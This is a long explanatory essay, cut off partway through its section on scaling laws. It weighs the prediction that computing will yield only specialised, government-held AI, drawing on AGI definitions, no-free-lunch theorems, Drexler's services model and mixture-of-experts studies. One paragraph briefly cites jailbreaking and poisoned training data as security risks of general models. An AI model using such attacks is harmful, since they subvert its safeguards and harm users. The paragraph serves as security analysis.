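# Will advanced computing produce general AI, or only specialised systems held by governments?

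## The prediction and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs to do tasks that people use their intelligence for, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, each program did one such task. In the 2020s, companies began to sell single programs that do many, and several of those companies say they intend to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the same range of mental abilities as a person.

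Some people expect that this will never happen. More powerful computers, on their view, will bring "virtual intelligences": programs of great use within limits, none of them a general mind. Because such programs will cost a lot to run and will matter in war and research, governments will keep them. Put as strongly as possible, the prediction makes four claims:

1. However much computing power grows, it will not yield general AI.
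2. It will yield specialised systems that are very good at their work.
3. States will be the main users of those systems, for military and scientific purposes.
4. The public will not get them.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A state could be the largest user of a program that anyone can buy. A company could keep a program from the public without handing it to a state. A military could take control of general AI as soon as it exists, in which case the prediction would be right that governments hold the systems but wrong that the systems are only specialised.

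The claims also differ in how evidence can support or refute them. Hardly anyone disputes that computing power yields useful specialised systems. The claim that it won't produce general AI has no date attached, so no number of failures can prove it, though one success would refute it. Testing it requires a resolution criterion, which is an observable condition, fixed in advance, for judging the claim true or false. It is easier to check who uses the systems and whether an ordinary person can buy or download them.

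### Where "virtual intelligence" comes from

The phrase has at least three meanings, and they disagree about what such a program lacks.

Many people know the distinction between virtual intelligence (VI) and AI from *Mass Effect*, a series of science-fiction games from the studio BioWare (SF Encyclopedia, "Mass Effect"). According to the games' own reference work, reproduced on the Mass Effect Wiki, a VI is advanced user-interface software that holds a convincing conversation but is not self-aware and cannot learn or act independently. One VI, Avina, appears as a purple hologram at public terminals and helps visitors find their way around, according to the games site Giant Bomb. An AI, by contrast, is self-aware, learns and makes its own decisions. Most science-fiction writers would also want self-awareness before they called a machine an AI, according to the SF Encyclopedia.

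These games use the prediction's vocabulary but reverse its account of which systems are restricted. Shops sell VIs in a range of stock personalities and hobbyists build their own, while the law restricts AI. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, by 2183 in the story only four corporations hold licences to develop AI for research, and humanity's own government has paid heavy fines for illegal AI work at one of its facilities. The fiction therefore lends some support to the idea that authorities would lock away a self-aware machine, but none to the idea that they would lock away a limited one.

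Engineers who work on virtual reality use the phrase differently. *Virtual Intelligence versus Artificial Intelligence*, an article published around 2022 on a site of the engineers' professional body IEEE, defines a VI as any AI deployed inside a virtual or augmented world, such as a character who guides visitors around a virtual museum. "Virtual" here describes where the program works and doesn't limit what it can do, so this meaning doesn't support the prediction.

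The most careful and most recent use of the phrase is in Christopher Horrocks's essay *Why "Virtual Intelligence"?*, revised in March 2026. Horrocks, who describes himself as a technologist at the University of Pennsylvania, applies it to large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn from huge bodies of text to produce likely continuations. He starts from the philosopher John Searle's 1980 distinction between weak and strong AI. Weak AI simulates intelligent behaviour to do a task. Strong AI is the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", as *Philosophy of AI* quotes Searle. Horrocks puts language models between the two because they range too widely to count as task-bound tools, yet he finds no agent in them. For him, an agent forms intentions, keeps to them over time, and can endorse or reject its own motives, whereas a language model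 answers a prompt. He holds that the intelligence users meet arises in the exchange between person and program.

In a comment under Horrocks's guide for new readers, a reader, Claude Schenosky, objected that this denial is too confident because nobody knows yet. The objection looks fair with regard to inner states. Horrocks does treat it as a sign of real commitment when a system expresses dissatisfaction and acts on it unprompted, everywhere it can, to its own disadvantage. A system that never does this has not shown that sign, but it may still have an inner life.

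Someone who predicts "only virtual intelligences" in Horrocks's sense has not ruled out general AI as most researchers define it. He writes in *A framework for Virtual Intelligence* that "Virtual Intelligence has no upper bound on capability", and a system that beat every human at every measurable task could still be a virtual intelligence (VI). He expects that what companies market as AGI will most likely be VI at very large scale.

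### Generality, autonomy and awareness

The word "virtual" can therefore mean that a program lacks generality, autonomy or awareness. Generality is the range of different tasks a program can do and how well it takes up new ones. Autonomy is the capacity to pursue an aim without a person directing each step. Awareness is any inner experience or sense of self. Both the VI of the games and Horrocks's VI lack autonomy and awareness. The games' VI could hardly be general either, because it cannot learn, but Horrocks's VI may have any degree of generality.

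A system can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, chose its own moves but could only play Go. A chatbot can discuss contract law, organic chemistry and baking, but may do nothing until someone types. Horrocks imagines a "Dumb Strong AI", a machine with little knowledge and narrow scope but with something like an inner life.

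The prediction that advanced computing will not produce general AI is a claim about generality, so it should be judged mainly on evidence about generality. Proof that some machine is conscious, or that none can be, would not make the prediction more or less likely. Autonomy is more relevant, because a program that needs constant supervision cannot take over a months-long project, and some definitions of AGI include autonomy for that reason.

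A single striking test result is weak evidence for or against general intelligence. Horrocks reports that most systems failed his "Carwash Test", a simple problem whose wording strongly suggests the wrong answer, and he takes this as a sign that they complete patterns instead of reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that if AI has a different profile of strengths from ours, very capable systems will sometimes fail at things that look obvious, and such errors do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. By the same argument, a high score on an IQ test does not justify assuming broad ability elsewhere.

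### Narrow, general-purpose and general

Narrow or specialised AI is a system for one task or a small family of tasks. *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, gives as examples chess programs and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people use for many tasks, including some that its makers never specifically trained it for. Aguirre's examples include GPT-4 and Claude. The boundary between the two categories is blurry. For example, Aguirre also counts MuZero as general-purpose, though DeepMind built it to master board games and video games.

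AGI requires more, and how much more depends on the definition. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, by the evaluation organisation METR, gives the common definition as a system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which requires autonomy and excludes tasks nobody pays for. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above the level of top experts in essentially everything, and concedes that no human meets that standard.

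In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises. An "emerging" system has broad but inconsistent abilities, comparable to those of an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level applies to narrow systems as well as general ones, so AlphaGo counts as a virtuoso narrow AI. The scale grades autonomy separately (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026). It does not require consciousness, because it considers only what a system can do, not how the system does it (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026).

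Whether the prediction fails can depend on how AGI is defined. A system that matched the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks would meet the common definition, or nearly meet it, but would fall far short of Aguirre's. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted by Simon Willison (January 2026), treats breadth alone as enough. He observes that every landmark system up to AlphaFold had one purpose and that language models broke the pattern, so "generality has been achieved". Most researchers also require a level of performance, but there is no agreed way to measure it. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing tests neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare systems robustly with people. The usable middle course is to define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and to state the exact definition wherever a result depends on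 it.

"General" must allow for some limits. If the prediction denied only that a machine could be good at everything, it would be true but trivial, since people are not good at everything. Ben Goertzel grants in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that every real system will be better at some problems than at others. He and Cassio Pennachin adopted "AGI" around 2002 as a book title, after the researcher Shane Legg suggested it. They avoided "strong AI" partly because Searle had already given that term a meaning about minds.

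Goertzel learned a few years later that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the human brain in speed and complexity, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. Such systems need not be "conscious" or have abilities their application does not require.

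Gubrud was writing about arms races. His paper, a draft for a conference talk, warned that self-replicating factories and fully automated military production would destabilise any confrontation between roughly equal powers. He expected the military to sponsor much of the research leading to these technologies, at least in the United States. This fits the prediction's assumption that states will badly want advanced AI, but his view of the technology was different. He thought a simple extrapolation of computer power showed that computers would match human brains, at equal cost, within a few decades. He also did not expect one state to keep a decisive lead. In the earliest known use of the term, generality was what made AI valuable to an army. The prediction instead links military value to specialised systems, and that link needs a separate argument.

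### Who holds which kind

Sorting systems by how broad they are and who can use them gives a grid of four combinations. "General" in this grid means a general-purpose model, whether or not it counts as AGI.

| | Open to the public | Held by states |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialised** | AlphaFold | Project Maven's early video-analysis software |
| **General** | GPT-4 and Claude | No publicly known model that a state built and keeps for itself; the nearest case is Claude Gov |

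The US Defense Department began Project Maven in 2017 with software that picked out objects in drone footage, which is the sort of system the prediction describes. AlphaFold is just as specialised and is useful to science, but researchers anywhere can run it, so specialisation alone does not keep a program under government control. Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic announced in June 2025 for US national security agencies only, is harder to classify. It is government-held if the test is who may use it, but a private company built it as a variant of models that it sells to everyone. A government can own a system, build it or decide who may use it without doing the other two.

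If the prediction is right, advanced systems will cluster in the top right cell and the bottom row will never contain an AGI. The public general-purpose models already in that row do not disprove the claim that AGI will never arrive, because they may fall short of whichever threshold one sets. They do count against the claim that all future systems will be specialised.

### Why the whole is less likely than its parts

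A prediction made of four claims comes true only if all four do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that general AI will not come, 0.95 to useful specialised systems, 0.5 to states as their main users and 0.4 to the public going without. These numbers are invented and carry no evidence. If the claims were independent, the chance of all four together would be

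0.6 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.114,

or about 11 per cent, although three of the four looked at least as likely as not.

The four claims are probably not independent. If states become the main users, the public is more likely to go without, since secrecy would help to explain both. If the last figure rises to 0.7 on the condition that states are the main users, and the others stay the same, the product becomes 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 20 per cent. However closely the claims are linked, the whole prediction cannot be more probable than any one of them. Here it cannot exceed 0.4, the probability that the public goes without. Someone who puts the chance that general AI never comes at 0.1 cannot give the whole prediction more than 0.1, whatever they believe about governments.

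## Theoretical arguments: must capable systems be specialised?

The claim that general AI will never come would be far more likely if theory showed that capable systems have to be specialised. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make the fullest recent case of this kind. One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Their argument has six steps:

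1. People are not truly general. They are good at what evolution required of them and cannot see what they are bad at.
2. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no single learning method is best for every problem.
3. Every real system has finite resources, and one that spends them on a few tasks will beat one that spreads them over many.
4. Training one system on many tasks can make it worse at some of them.
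5. Planning in arbitrary environments is intractable in the worst case.
6. Models that look general do their best work by specialising internally.

They conclude that AI research should give up generality as its goal. Most of the premises are at least partly true, but it is less clear that they rule out AGI rather than something much more demanding.

### Are people general?

Yann LeCun argued on a podcast that "general intelligence" really refers to human intelligence, which is highly specialised, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. As an example, he said that people play chess badly because they lack the memory to search through the tree of possible moves.

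Goldfeder and colleagues take the example further, arguing that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. He may be the best human player ever, but writing a program that beats him is not particularly hard. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. They attribute this to evolution, which tuned people for survival in the physical world rather than for chess.

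Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis used "general" for a system whose architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he described brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, meaning they come close to an idealised computer that can run any program. He also found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

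Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, limits on memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. This seems right. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is weak anyway, because a laptop is also an approximate Turing machine and nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason.

However, this does little to support the prediction. If people are specialised, a machine with the same specialisations would still meet the common definition of AGI, which requires only human-level ability. The four authors' main objection to most human-centred definitions of AGI is to the name. They call these definitions inconsistent because a system that met them would not deserve the word "general".

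They call one definition of human-level AI infeasible. That definition, from Morris and colleagues, the Google DeepMind group behind the scale of AGI levels, requires performance at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. The objection is that no system with finite resources could perform so many tasks directly, without adapting to each. This is a claim about what can be built, and it depends on the remaining steps of the argument.

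### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and others proved the first no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a compact version for programs that learn to sort things into classes. The learner sees the correct labels for some inputs and must guess the labels of the others. Suppose that every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely. Then, for any learner whatsoever, the expected share of wrong guesses on the unseen inputs is

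(|Y| − 1) / |Y|,

where |Y| is the number of possible labels. With two labels, every learner is wrong half the time. With ten, every learner is wrong nine times out of ten. Random guessing does equally well.

A three-day weather example shows why. Each day is either dry or wet, so there are eight possible sequences. A learner sees the weather on Monday and Tuesday and must predict Wednesday's. One learner, the copier, predicts the same weather as Tuesday, and another, the contrarian, predicts the opposite.

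| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday (unseen) | Copier's guess | Contrarian's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | dry | dry | dry, right | wet, wrong |
| dry | dry | wet | dry, wrong | wet, right |
| dry | wet | dry | wet, wrong | dry, right |
| dry | wet | wet | wet, right | dry, wrong |
| wet | dry | dry | dry, right | wet, wrong |
| wet | dry | wet | dry, wrong | wet, right |
| wet | wet | dry | wet, wrong | dry, right |
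| wet | wet | wet | wet, right | dry, wrong |

Each method is right in four of the eight sequences. No method could do better, because whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday, two sequences remain possible, one with a dry Wednesday and one with a wet Wednesday, and any guess is right in exactly one of them. If all eight sequences are equally likely, past weather gives no information about future weather.

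A second form of the theorem does not use the average. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) describes it as the result that every learner fails on some tasks where other learners succeed. For example, the copier always fails on the sequence dry, dry, wet, while the contrarian always gets it right.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers literally everything computable. They are right, since no program can be the best learner for every conceivable problem. But the theorem also applies to the human brain, and one person can still learn law, cookery and chess. The theorem therefore cannot by itself rule out a machine with the same breadth.

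### Real problems are not drawn evenly

The theorem's conclusion about averages assumes that every possible problem is equally likely, and hardly anyone thinks the world is like that. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under that assumption, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

In the weather example, if the all-dry and all-wet sequences each have a probability of 30 per cent and the other six share the remaining 40 per cent equally, the copier is right about 73 per cent of the time and the contrarian about 27 per cent. The copier does better because its rule, which hasn't changed, suits this weather.

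*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, concerns methods that search for the best solution among many. It starts from the result that all such methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that any reshuffling of a problem's outputs gives a problem that is also in the set. For example, the sequences with exactly one wet day form a closed set, because moving the wet day produces another such sequence. The sequences in which rain never stops once it has started do not form a closed set, because they include dry, dry, wet but not dry, wet, dry. Igel and Toussaint argue that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed in this way.

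Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, try to identify what real problems have in common. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million ones in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because the shortest program is about as long as the list of results. Nearly all possible data are like the coin tosses, and at most one random string in 1,024 can be shortened by 11 bits or more. Ordinary neural networks, however, can compress real data substantially.

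The networks also seem to favour simple patterns in areas they were not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays, rearranged them as images, and fed them to networks built for computer vision. The networks learned from the tables even though the data had no spatial structure to exploit, and their solutions were simple enough to guarantee most of the accuracy they achieved. The language model GPT-3 was strongly biased towards number sequences that short formulas could generate, and language models with random, untrained parameters had the same bias. If real problems mostly have simple structure and one kind of network favours simple structure, that kind of network can be used in many fields.

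Wolpert accepts part of this reply. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he writes that the theorems should in no sense be read as advocating a uniform distribution. But he warns that showing the real distribution to be uneven does not, on its own, justify a particular method. In the weather example, if the 30 per cent probabilities went to the two alternating sequences (dry, wet, dry and wet, dry, wet), the contrarian would win by the same margin. A method does well to the extent that it fits the problems it is used on, and somebody has to show that it fits them. Wolpert also objects that people who try to refute the theorems with the mathematics of complexity just assume that simple problems are more likely.

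His objection is fair, but it does not strengthen the prediction. One system could learn the tasks people care about if those tasks share enough structure, and a theorem about all possible tasks cannot establish whether they do. Goldblum's experiments are some evidence that they do, but fall well short of showing this for most human work.

### A formula for general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already put a preference for simple problems at the centre of a mathematical definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they survey definitions by psychologists and boil them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn this into a score:

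Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game, a puzzle or a job.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
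- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, in bits.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that one adds up the results, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's final score.

An environment with a 10-bit description therefore gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, followed by 58. The correct answer on an IQ test is 10 because people regard the simpler rule as the intelligent choice.

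Narrowness lowers a system's score, because a pure specialist collects high rewards in a few environments and little in the rest. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

No program can calculate K exactly in general, so any practical test based on the measure has to approximate it. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes such a test hard to build. The appeal to Occam's razor is controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

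Goldfeder and colleagues classify the definition as infeasible because no finite system could perform strongly in every computable environment. They are right that no finite system could get a perfect score, but the formula doesn't set a minimum score for generality. It gives every agent a score, and one agent can be more general than another without either being good at everything. If generality comes in degrees, we can't tell from the impossibility of a perfect score whether a machine can reach the human level.

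### Finite resources, conflicting tasks and hard plans

The argument from finite resources is that a system will do better on a finite set of tasks if it concentrates on them. If it divides a fixed amount of energy equally among n tasks, each task gets 1/n of it, and that share goes to zero as n goes to infinity.

The set of cognitive tasks that people do is large but finite, so the share of a general system's resources available for each task never reaches zero. Its total resources can also grow. With a thousand times a specialist's resources, a general system could give each of a thousand tasks as much as the specialist gives its one. The prediction is explicitly about increasingly powerful computers, which would loosen this constraint. A specialist will still often be more efficient, performing better at its own task than a general system with equal resources.

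Tasks can also share resources. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) favour specialised AI, but in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* they report a result that counts against their position, known as Stein's paradox. When someone estimates three or more quantities from separate sets of data, there is a way of combining all the data that never has a larger expected error overall than estimating each quantity from its own data, and sometimes has a smaller one. They reply that combining the data may take far more computation, and that some of the data may be private or deliberately corrupted.

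Sharing parameters between tasks can also reduce performance, which engineers call negative transfer. Neural networks learn by making small adjustments to their parameters, and two tasks may require opposite adjustments to the same ones. Goldfeder and colleagues treat negative transfer as a reason to specialise, but grant that when tasks have a common structure, learning one can improve performance on another. Which effect dominates depends on the tasks, the size of the network and the training, so researchers have to measure it.

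Planning is also difficult because the number of possible states doubles with each yes-or-no fact about the world, so a problem with only 30 such facts has more than a billion. For several standard classes of planning problem, theorists have proved that the worst cases are intractable. A specialised system can avoid many of these cases by restricting the situations it handles. People cannot solve the worst cases either, but they still plan weddings and military campaigns because they seldom need the best possible plan for an arbitrary world. The four authors accept that planning is possible in practice, but argue that there is no reason to expect broad generality to require little computation.

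Proponents of specialisation cite examples from nature and commerce. An animal that can live in many habitats is rarely the best adapted to any of them, and firms that perform too poorly disappear. They argue that AI systems face the same pressure. But selection does not always favour specialists. Most offices use general-purpose computers, although a chip designed for a single calculation would do that calculation faster, because buying and maintaining a separate machine for every job would cost more than the extra speed is worth.

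### Specialists inside a general model

Many large language models use a "mixture of experts" design. Some layers contain dozens of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues cite this design as evidence that generality has limits. They argue that such models look general but reach their best performance through internal specialisation.

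Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, checked whether the experts divide the work by subject. They gave three such models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine fields such as mathematics, law and business, and biomedicine. For each pair of fields, they compared the sets of experts that the router favoured most. They measured overlap as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical sets. Two sets of eight experts with seven in common would score 7/9, or 0.78. The average overlap was about 0.87 in each of the three models.

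A small "standing committee" of experts thus did much of the processing in every field. Wang and colleagues found that the committee handled mainly reasoning structure and grammar, while experts outside it held the knowledge of particular fields. Such a committee formed even in a model whose designers had added permanently active experts for common knowledge, hoping the others would specialise.

The three models are small by current standards, with 7 to 30 billion parameters. By default, the researchers recorded the router's choices at the last token (word fragment) of each question, where multiple-choice questions on all subjects may look alike, and this could inflate the overlap. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that these models' breadth comes from a collection of separate specialists.

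Even a perfect division of labour inside the model would give little support to the prediction. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest counting a system as general if outsiders can ask it to do a large number of tasks, however it is organised internally. Someone who asks one model for a contract and then for a proof has used a general-purpose system, whichever experts inside the model did the work. Goldfeder and colleagues nearly concede this. They doubt that an AI which folds both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at folding proteins unless it specialised internally, an exception that leaves room for a single system that does both very well.

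### What the specialists want to build

The paper's proposal is further from the prediction than its title suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills.

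The virtual intelligence of *Mass Effect* cannot learn, so it would fail this test. A system that passed would surpass people at any human task after some training, and if the training were quick, it would meet most definitions of AGI even if it were called something else. Anyone who cites LeCun in support of "only virtual intelligences" is using his criticism of the word "general" but leaving out what he expects to be possible.

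The authors also accept the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that methods which make good use of growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They think it is compatible with specialisation. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

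LeCun argues that today's language models accumulate mistakes because they produce text one token at a time. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, the chance that n steps are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent after 100 steps and less than one in 20,000 after 1,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, so it is least reliable for systems that check their own work. The argument also applies to only one design, and LeCun and his co-authors recommend others, especially "world models", which predict how a situation will develop and use those predictions to plan.

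### General ability from many services

The four authors expect progress to come from modular systems that combine specialised parts. Eric Drexler had developed a version of this idea in a 2019 technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He thought it more useful to look at how people develop and use AI, which is mostly as a set of services, with different systems for translation, face recognition and circuit design. People discussing advanced AI at the time usually imagined one very intelligent agent pursuing its own goals.

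In Drexler's model, AI becomes general by adding services. Developing a new AI service is itself a task, and AI can increasingly help with it. Once some services can build others, the collection can expand to cover any task that someone wants done, possibly at a level far above human ability. The collection as a whole then has general intelligence, though no single component needs to have it. Drexler also argues that a system can do a job well without continuing to learn on the job, and that its developers can improve it elsewhere.

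If this model is correct, the world could have general AI even if every component were specialised. The prediction would hold for the individual programs but not for what people could do with them. Whether the collection counts as AGI depends on whether the definition requires a single system.

Drexler argued that unified general agents would offer no compelling advantage over a good set of services. Critics objected that people will build them anyway because they would be profitable. The owner of a general agent could tell it to earn money with almost no supervision, which is harder with a set of separate tools. Some critics extended the argument to war, where an agent that sees the whole situation at once may react faster than a group of services that have to coordinate, and a country whose rival automates its forces may feel compelled to do the same. Others replied that armed forces want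 large numbers of cheap drones and equipment that behaves as it did in testing. Those preferences favour specialised systems, but they do not show that general ones are useless to a military.

In 2023, after the arrival of large language models, Drexler reviewed his own report. He thought the basic picture had held up well, since people were mostly using AI for services. But he had expected specialised systems to provide the specialised services, and a single general technology was now providing many of them. He had also argued that general agents would be complicated to design, because each would have to combine so many different functions. He wrote that language models had weakened this argument significantly but not decisively. He now thought general agents might be easier to reach than he had assumed, and that people would probably build them even though services reduced the need for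 them.

He also found that generality makes specialisation easier. Developers can adapt a broad model to a particular job with extra training or instructions. In this pattern, they build specialised products from general models, whereas the prediction treats general and specialised AI as alternatives.

### Should AI be specialised?

Some advocates of specialised AI think general systems are a bad idea, without claiming they are impossible. In an April 2025 column in the Taipei Times, Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired*, wrote that he suspected specialised intelligences would be cheaper and more reliable than a general one for most needs.

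El-Mhamdi and colleagues develop the case in detail, starting with security. A general model needs enormous amounts of varied data, mostly from the web, and the more varied the data, the harder it is to spot private or malicious material in it. More parameters make it easier for an attacker to plant false data without being detected. Models that accept longer inputs also give users more ways to "jailbreak" them, which means wording a request so that the model breaks its own rules.

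They then appeal to ordinary engineering practice. Engineers divide a complicated system into modules with clearly defined jobs, so that they can test each one separately and give it only the access it needs. An AI model that only has to answer questions should not have access to the internet, the files or the webcam, so that the damage is limited if someone hacks it. Their example of a successful module is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only that, experts have been able to study it for decades, and it is widely used in software.

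Accountability is another argument for specialisation, because it is easier to hold a system to account if someone has specified what it should and should not do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare specialisation to the separation of powers in a constitution, which stops any one body from making, applying and judging the law. They also criticise the European Union's AI Act for putting more restrictions on some specialised models than on general ones. They note that nobody would give a general practitioner more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on an eye.

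This approach has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Translation and content recommendation are valuable tasks, but no one can specify exactly what a correct result would be. A tool that fits one set of circumstances too closely may fail when they change. Incentives also often favour generality. Technology companies gain from offering everything in one connected package, and an organisation that wants to be autonomous and resilient may prefer to be general itself, even if others would be unwise to depend on it. The paper adds that for a country in a tense geopolitical situation, control over a whole chain of production could be a matter of national security.

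These are arguments about what people should build, and they make sense only if general systems are possible. The arguments could still help the prediction come true if governments or buyers acted on them, but the cause would be a political choice, not a limit of computing.

### What is possible and what is only efficient

Of these arguments, only the no-free-lunch theorem and the worst-case results on planning limit what any system could do. They rule out a system that does well on every conceivable problem. Human brains face the same limits, so neither result rules out a machine that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

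The arguments from finite resources, negative transfer and internal routing are about cost and performance. They give good reason to expect specialised systems to survive wherever excellence at one task is worth paying for, which supports the prediction's claim about useful specialised AI. They would rule out general AI only if breadth remained prohibitively expensive however much computing power grew, and none of the papers shows that it would.

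Theory also does not show that AGI will arrive. Goldblum's results make it plausible that one learner can cover many fields, and Drexler's model describes a route to general ability through specialised parts, but neither establishes when AGI would arrive or how much computing power would be enough.

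## Experiments: what more computing power has produced

Since about 2020, AI companies have spent heavily on testing what more computing power does, by giving similar programs increasing amounts of computation and measuring what changes. The prediction that advanced computing will produce only specialised systems would look strong if the extra computation only made programs better at tasks they could already do, and weaker if it also let them do new kinds of tasks.

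### From calculation to ability

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, the developer runs text through the model, which assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this for trillions of tokens.

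Training a model on the single task of predicting the next token can make it general-purpose because the text is varied. Learning some algebra helps it predict the last line of a proof, some arithmetic helps with the total on a bill, and some Portuguese helps with the reply to a letter in that language.

Developers then train the model further through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a checker marks the attempt, and the training program makes the kind of reasoning that succeeded more likely. This requires a way to recognise a correct solution, but nobody has to write one out beforehand. Programming and mathematics suit the method well because a computer can often mark the attempts.

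Developers can also use more computation on each answer, by letting the model reason at length before it replies or by having it make many attempts and choosing among them. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has a 99.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. But the extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify a correct one.

### The scaling law of 2022

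*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that prediction error in pre-training falls along a smooth curve as developers increase a model's parameters, data and compute. Some of these trends held across a range of more than ten-million-fold. The paper recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger models.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed about the split. This DeepMind group trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They summarised their results in a formula:

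L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average prediction error per token. For a single token it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one tenth costs 2.30.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that no model could avoid, because people's next words are not fully predictable.
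- A/N^α is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β the extra error from limited training.

A, B, E, α and β are constants that the researchers choose to fit the measurements. A second formula gives the cost of training:

C ≈ 6ND

C is compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. The factor of 6 covers both making a prediction and working out the adjustments, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains.

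Hoffmann's group tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla,

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP.

That was nearly 200 times the largest budget in their fixed-budget experiments, so the run tested whether the pattern would continue.

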